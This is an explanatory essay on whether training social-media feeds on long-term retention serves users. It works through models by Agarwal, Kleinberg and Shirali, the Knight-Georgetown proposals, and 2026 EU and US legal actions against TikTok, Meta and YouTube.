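Published papers are a poor sample of what platforms do. A company has little reason to write about a click predictor it has used for years, and conferences reward new methods, so papers on retention could multiply while most feeds stayed the same. Failed attempts to lengthen a horizon are also less likely to be published. Claims to be first depend heavily on definitions. Cai and colleagues described their work as among the first to optimise retention directly in short video, four years after JD.com included the time until a user's return in its reward.

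Publication can lag behind practice too. At the 2024 workshop, several platforms reported that users' predicted answers to survey questions about individual items correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Academic research doesn't fill the gap. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports little or no published work on how people's experience of a recommender changes over time, or even on how long a change takes to have its effect.

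A better test would compare the same platform's main feed at different dates. X comes closest to allowing this, because it published its ranking weights in both 2023 and 2026. The weights changed, but both versions score each post by adding up predicted reactions to that post. Outsiders can't tell from the weights alone how far ahead X's staff were looking when they chose them.

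## Whether a longer horizon serves users

Suppose a platform overcame these obstacles and could train its feed directly on how much people use it over the next year. There is an appealing argument that its users would benefit. A misleading headline can get a click and autoplay can take up an evening, but people eventually notice which services leave them worse off and stop using them. On this view, the main problem with optimising for engagement is that platforms measure it too early.

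The argument has two premises:

1. Over a long enough period, people return more to a service the better it is for them.
2. A platform with a long horizon shows people whatever makes them return most.

If both premises are true, the platform will show people what is best for them, even if it pursues only revenue. Premise 1 is the more doubtful. A weaker version, that people won't keep returning to something that is bad for them, is easier to believe, but it isn't enough, because a feed can be slightly better than nothing for its users and still be much worse than the feed they could have had.

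### Inferring value from return visits

Researchers at Meta make the most careful version of the argument in *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024). They accept that people sometimes return on impulse, but suggest that impulse and value affect return visits over different timescales. An evening of gossip might make someone reopen the app an hour later but have no effect by the next day, while a video that taught them to fix a bicycle might make them more likely to open the app all week.

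Their model is a Hawkes process, a random process in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Here the events are visits. If a user's only earlier visit was t days ago, they return at a rate of

rate = μ + a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)

μ is the rate at which they would visit anyway. a₁ is the number of extra visits that the earlier one triggers through impulse, and a₂ is the number it triggers through value. b₁ and b₂ determine how fast the two effects fade, and the model assumes that impulse fades faster. If there were several earlier visits, their effects add up.

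The table compares a gripping session (a₁ = 0.4, a₂ = 0.1) with a useful one (a₁ = 0.1, a₂ = 0.4). The fading rates, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1, come from the researchers' simulations and are taken here as rates per day.

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day, gripping session | Extra visits per day, useful session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |
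| Total extra visits | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each session directly triggers half an extra visit, so a platform that only counted visits couldn't tell the sessions apart, but the timing differs. The software uses the times of a user's visits and the content of each session to find the impulsive tastes, reflective tastes and fading rates that best explain the record. It then ranks items by the reflective tastes alone.

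Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, enough data would reveal both sets of tastes. The sessions have to vary enough to test every dimension of taste, and the two effects have to fade at different rates. What the feed shows also can't depend on when the user visited before. This last condition would be hard to meet in a real feed, which uses each visit to decide what to show on the next.

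The researchers tested the method only on simulated users whose visits followed the model. Ranking by the estimated reflective tastes gave the highest utility available. Ranking by both sets of tastes together, their stand-in for engagement, gave about half as much once the two sets were even slightly opposed. One of the tests used about a million sessions from a single user, which would take someone who opened an app ten times a day 280 years to produce. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike.

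A more basic difficulty is that the mathematics only separates effects that fade quickly from effects that fade slowly, and the model assumes that the slow effects are value. Habits can also fade slowly (over weeks in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues), so the software could count posts that feed a habit as posts that people value. Agarwal and colleagues say their model leaves out long-term addictive behaviour.

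They also warn against simply maximising daily active users, because a platform could do this with moreish content, which makes people want more whether or not it does them any good. Even this version of the argument therefore supports optimising for what people value, using return visits as evidence of it, rather than optimising for retention itself.

### An impulsive and a reflective self

Agarwal and colleagues took the idea of two competing selves from an earlier model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022). *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, but it misjudges what they want because it relies on what they do.

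In the model, a user sees one item at a time. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. The time would be worth W per item if the user spent it elsewhere. Once the reflective self has had enough, it wants to leave. But each item has a probability p of gripping the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without thinking. A visit therefore has a wanted part, followed by an unwanted part in which the user gains nothing and loses W per item. On average,

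value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to visit at all, and does so only if it expects the visit to be worthwhile.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The wanted part then lasts five items on average and is worth 5 more than the alternative. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its content more moreish without making it better.

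| Moreishness, p | Items per visit | Value of a visit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | The user stops visiting | 0 |

Until the user quits, every increase in p makes visits longer and less valuable. Use is highest at the point where the user gets nothing from the service. The platform could also have reached ten items per visit by holding the reflective self's interest for longer, with q = 0.9 and p = 0, and each visit would then be worth 10. Both visits last ten items, so the platform can't tell from session length whether the user has gained 10 or nothing.

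Kleinberg and colleagues don't treat moreishness as always bad, because gripping content is sometimes better content. If v in this example rose by 0.8 for each unit of p, the value of a visit would increase from 5 to 6 as p went from 0 to 0.5, then fall, reaching zero at a p of about 0.9.

A longer horizon would help a platform in this model avoid driving people away. In practice, users may take months to realise that a service is no longer worth visiting, and a platform that measured use over a year would notice when they left. It would then reduce p to just below five-sixths, where people still visit and stay the longest, but it would have no reason to reduce p further. Optimising for retention therefore protects users from a service that is worse than nothing, but it doesn't lead the platform to offer them anything much better. In this model the weaker version of premise 1 is true, but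 premise 1 itself is false.

### Returning without wanting to

Even the weaker version depends on the reflective self deciding when to open the app. Hoang, a lecturer in marketing at the University of Leicester, interviewed 32 people who considered their own use excessive, and some described opening apps without deciding to. One said of TikTok that "my thumb was reaching to its old spot on reflex". Interviews with people who already think they have a problem can't show how common this is. But if the impulsive self can also start a visit, people may keep returning to a service that makes them worse off.

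*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists habit, compulsion and a lack of alternatives among the reasons why people return to services that don't satisfy them. A lack of alternatives is the easiest to overlook. If a child's football club posts its fixtures on only one app, the parents will open that app every week however bad the feed is, so their excellent retention doesn't measure the quality of the recommendations.

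But their own experiment gives the retention argument some support. They studied "tolerance", which means continuing with an item after realising you don't want it. In surveys of 6,644 and 3,864 people, tolerance was a recurring source of frustration and wasted time. An ordinary recommender counts a tolerated video as a success. The researchers changed the training labels on a video platform with millions of users so that signs of tolerance no longer counted as full interest, and next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%.

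In this case, at least, showing people fewer videos they regretted watching made them slightly more likely to return. But the researchers measured only next-day retention. Tolerated videos also resemble clickbait, because people realise while watching that the video has let them down. People who open an app on reflex may never notice that kind of disappointment.

Some content raises retention without disappointing users. As noted earlier, platforms that demote nudity, insults and fiercely partisan posts have often lost visits. Asking users what they want doesn't settle whether demoting these posts was good for them. Insiders report that answers to questions such as "was this worth your time?" mostly track engagement, and that people often rate misinformation as informative. Platforms have been disappointed to find that users feel fairly positive about content the platforms would rather not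 show. One exception is a Facebook survey that asked people whether they wanted to see more posts like the one in front of them. Using the answers apparently improved both retention and several measures of quality.

The survey may come too soon. A question asked straight after a post may record the same immediate reaction as a click, and people might answer differently a week later. But some people may like partisan insults and still endorse reading them after thinking it over. If user value means what people would endorse on reflection about their own use, those posts have high user value, even if they make life worse for everyone they insult. The objection to showing them is then that they harm other people, which a platform wouldn't detect from the readers' own behaviour, however long it measured it.

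### How far ahead a user must plan

Users can also try to improve the feed themselves by refusing to engage with what they don't want to see again. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how patient they have to be for this to work.

In the model, an algorithm that maximises engagement can recommend either a tempting item, which holds everyone's attention for longer, or a less tempting one, which some users get more out of. A user's reflective self decides whether to engage, and their impulsive self decides for how long. In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while they work but also loves a singer whose songs distract them. Whenever they let one of those songs play, they listen for a long time, so choosing the singer again serves the algorithm's objective.

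To get calm music, they have to turn the singer off, which has a cost because they do enjoy the songs. Suppose a calm track is worth 10 to them while they work, and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. Refusing the song loses 8 now, but every later recommendation is then worth 10 instead of 8. If they discount each later recommendation by a factor of γ, refusing is worthwhile when γ is above 8/10. Using the same effective horizon as before, this means

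1/(1 − γ) > 10/(10 − 8) = 5

A listener who looks fewer than five recommendations ahead gives in, and the algorithm keeps playing the singer. If the singer's songs were worth 9.5, the listener would have to look 20 recommendations ahead to resist them, but only two ahead if the songs were worth 5. Steering the algorithm therefore takes the most patience when the tempting item is nearly as good as the alternative. Each lapse then loses the listener little, but the losses can add up over thousands of recommendations.

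The threshold applies when too few other users share the listener's taste to influence what the algorithm plays by default. It depends on the user's rewards and not on the algorithm's discount factor, so planning further ahead doesn't lower it. A far-sighted algorithm does help when more users share the taste, because it responds to a smaller drop in engagement.

A button that takes a little effort to use can lower the threshold, because it lets users show that they don't want an item without refusing it entirely. In the music example, suppose the effort of pressing the button counts as 1, and calm tracks hold the listener's attention for half as long as the singer's songs. By Shirali's formula, the listener then has to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead instead of 5.

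Shirali's results are purely theoretical. The model assumes that users know exactly how much they will get out of each item, and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. It also covers a single session, so it doesn't show whether people can steer a feed over months. The people with the most to gain from steering may also be the least able to do it, since someone who opens an app on reflex probably isn't thinking about how their choices will affect later recommendations.

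### Clickbait, a compulsive feed and a language course

Retention and user value sometimes coincide. The table gives three hypothetical cases and compares each with an ordinary item or service of the same kind.

| | Use this week | Use over a year | User value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | Higher | Lower | Low |
| Compulsive video feed | Higher | Higher | Low |
| Language course that the user finishes | Higher | Lower | High |

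The retention argument describes clickbait best. A platform with a long enough horizon stops showing clickbait without needing to know anything about user value.

When use is compulsive, a longer horizon makes a platform overvalue the feed even more. Suppose someone watches short videos for two hours every night, wishes they didn't, and is still doing it a year later. A platform that counts only one night credits the feed with two hours, while one that counts the whole year credits it with 730 and has a much stronger reason to protect it. A long enough horizon would also count the loss if the person eventually deleted the app in disgust, but many people never do.

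The language course fails in the opposite way. Suppose a student pays $10 a month and after six months has learned enough Spanish to get by on holiday. They stop there, satisfied, having paid $60. A version that stretched the same lessons over a year with daily streaks and extra revision would earn $120. If the company judged the two versions by how many students were still active in month nine, it would choose the slower one. The company might do better by looking even further ahead, since a satisfied student could come back for French or recommend the course to friends. But not every student will do so, and some services, such as an app for planning a wedding, have few repeat customers.

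The same problem affects the experiment at Wantedly, where someone who had found a job and stopped logging in counted as a lost user. Agarwal and colleagues' method could similarly undervalue the last lesson of a course, because it triggers no further visits.

In the table, clickbait and the finished course have the same pattern of use: a burst of activity, after which people leave. A platform can't tell from this pattern alone whether it has cheated them or given them what they came for. To find out, it would need to ask them or let them state their goals in advance.

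### What the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends that recommender systems serve people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", and it ranks the evidence platforms could use to identify them. It ranks what users say through controls and settings highest. If a platform can't offer such controls, or few people use them, the accounts that people choose to follow can indicate what they want in the long term. The platform can also survey some users and train a model on their answers to predict everyone else's. Or it could ask small groups of users to deliberate at length about how the feed should work, and apply their conclusions to all users.

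The Institute uses the phrase "long-term", but its proposal is mainly about what platforms measure. It says that predictions of long-term value need support from desires users have expressed, not only from ambiguous behaviour such as return visits. A platform that optimised for use over the next five years but never asked its users anything would fall short of the proposal despite its very long horizon.

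The Institute also suggests a check from outside the company. If surveys find that a meaningful number of users regret their time on a platform, or feel they have lost control of it, the design is failing them. This check would separate the three cases better than retention does, because people would probably report regretting the clickbait and the compulsive feed, but not the course they finished.

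Asking people has its own problems. The Knight-Georgetown Institute acknowledges that only a fraction of users use the controls, and that surveys usually reach a small share of them. The people who answer may also be the least likely to use a service compulsively. And if people rate misinformation as worth their time, a model that predicts their ratings will recommend it. Questions about a whole month of use might avoid some of these problems, since they ask for a judgement instead of a reaction, but the platform can't tell from the answers which posts shaped that judgement.

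### The European Commission and TikTok

In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the Commission objected to autoplay, push notifications and infinite scroll, and said infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode". ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them.

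These demands are about the app's design and don't directly concern the length of the horizon or what the ranking counts. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, infinite scroll raises p because it removes moments when the reflective self could take over. Without it, people might leave sooner even if the recommendations stayed the same. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the effect of such features depends on the content. Autoplay that starts the next lesson of a course may benefit the user, and a ban on autoplay would remove that too.

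A second finding, from November 2026, is about the recommendations themselves. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks the feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image, because it treats watching such a video as a sign of interest. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want and stop using viewing time as a signal. It also found that the "not interested" button may do little, because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight. If so, users have the kind of low-effort signal that Shirali recommends, but the algorithm makes too little use of it.

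This demand concerns what the platform measures, not the length of its horizon. TikTok could remove viewing time from its ranking and still use A/B tests to pick whichever version brought people back most often over six months. Those tests might gradually restore much of what the change had removed.

TikTok rejects this finding too, saying in a statement quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* that the Commission's claims "distort our platform's architecture". The Commission also issued a preliminary finding on the protection of minors in July, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*. None of the three findings is final.

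### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

American courts have heard similar complaints as claims for damages. In March 2026, in the first such case to go to trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. In the same week, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for harm to children, and the case has led to penalties of $942 million, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026).

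The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict, Law360 reports in *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

No other Los Angeles case of this kind had reached a verdict by early November. The plaintiff in a case due for trial in August settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, then dropped the claims against Meta. The next trial combined the claims of two teenagers, who blamed features including autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive use. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with both, the second after jury selection had begun. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, which ended the trial before it had properly started. Morris's *Meta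 reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* cites Bloomberg figures showing that about 9,800 cases are still pending against the four companies.

Meta also settled with 52 attorneys general in August, several days into a separate trial in California. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the settlement at $17.1 billion, while other reports put it at about $18 billion. Meta agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. Part of the deal depends on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes, such as limiting daily screen time. Florida rejected the settlement as too small and says it will go to trial.

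The lawsuits over autoplay and infinite scroll, like the Commission's February finding, target design features. A daily time limit instead caps what a platform can gain from a habit on any one day, regardless of what its ranking optimises for or over what period. But a limit on the whole app counts an hour of mathematics lessons the same as an hour of scrolling, so it doesn't require the platform to find out which of them the teenager values.

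None of these cases requires platforms to abandon ranking, and some users wouldn't want them to. Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who has advised Meta, told Sataua (2026), in *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*, that he had switched his Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring, and gone back to the ranked feed because it benefited him in some ways. His return looks the same as anyone else's in the company's figures, even though he made the choice after trying the alternative and thinking about it. Magid would prefer less aggressive recommendations that rely more on the friends and interests a person has chosen. This is also a proposal about what to count.

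### Critics of the addiction claim

Some critics think the verdicts rest on a mistake. In Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that social media doesn't appear to be inherently harmful to children, and that lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. He quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, who says psychologists disagree about whether heavy social media use can count as an addiction. Much of the research relies on self-reports, and many heavy users show no clinical impairment unless they already had problems. Nesi thinks "addiction" may describe a small number of people who can't stop despite serious harm to their lives, but not the vast majority of users. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made a similar distinction in court between clinical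 addiction and "problematic use".

Other researchers see signs of compulsion in a sizeable minority. KIOS's *Research points to how companies could make social media less addictive* describes a study of 11- and 12-year-olds in which about 16% said they had tried and failed to use social media less. Those with compulsive use were also more likely to have depression and attention problems a year later, after the researchers adjusted for their initial mental health. This correlation is based on questionnaires, so it is open to some of the objections Nesi describes. The findings are also compatible with her view, since a child can try and fail to cut down without being addicted.

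The dispute matters more for court cases than for deciding what a feed should optimise for. A plaintiff claiming damages has to show that a service injured them. The guest who eats too many potato chips has no diagnosis or injury, but would still have been better off if the host had moved the bowl. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction, and their result depends only on moreishness. A platform could therefore accept everything Nesi says and still have good reason to measure regret.

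Her view does affect how the platform should measure it. If serious harm is limited to a few people, it will barely change an average across all users, whether of retention or of survey answers. If 2% of users are badly harmed and the rest are mildly pleased, the average user is still mildly pleased, and those harmed may also be among the users who return most often. The platform would have to examine its heaviest users separately and ask them whether they want to use it that much.
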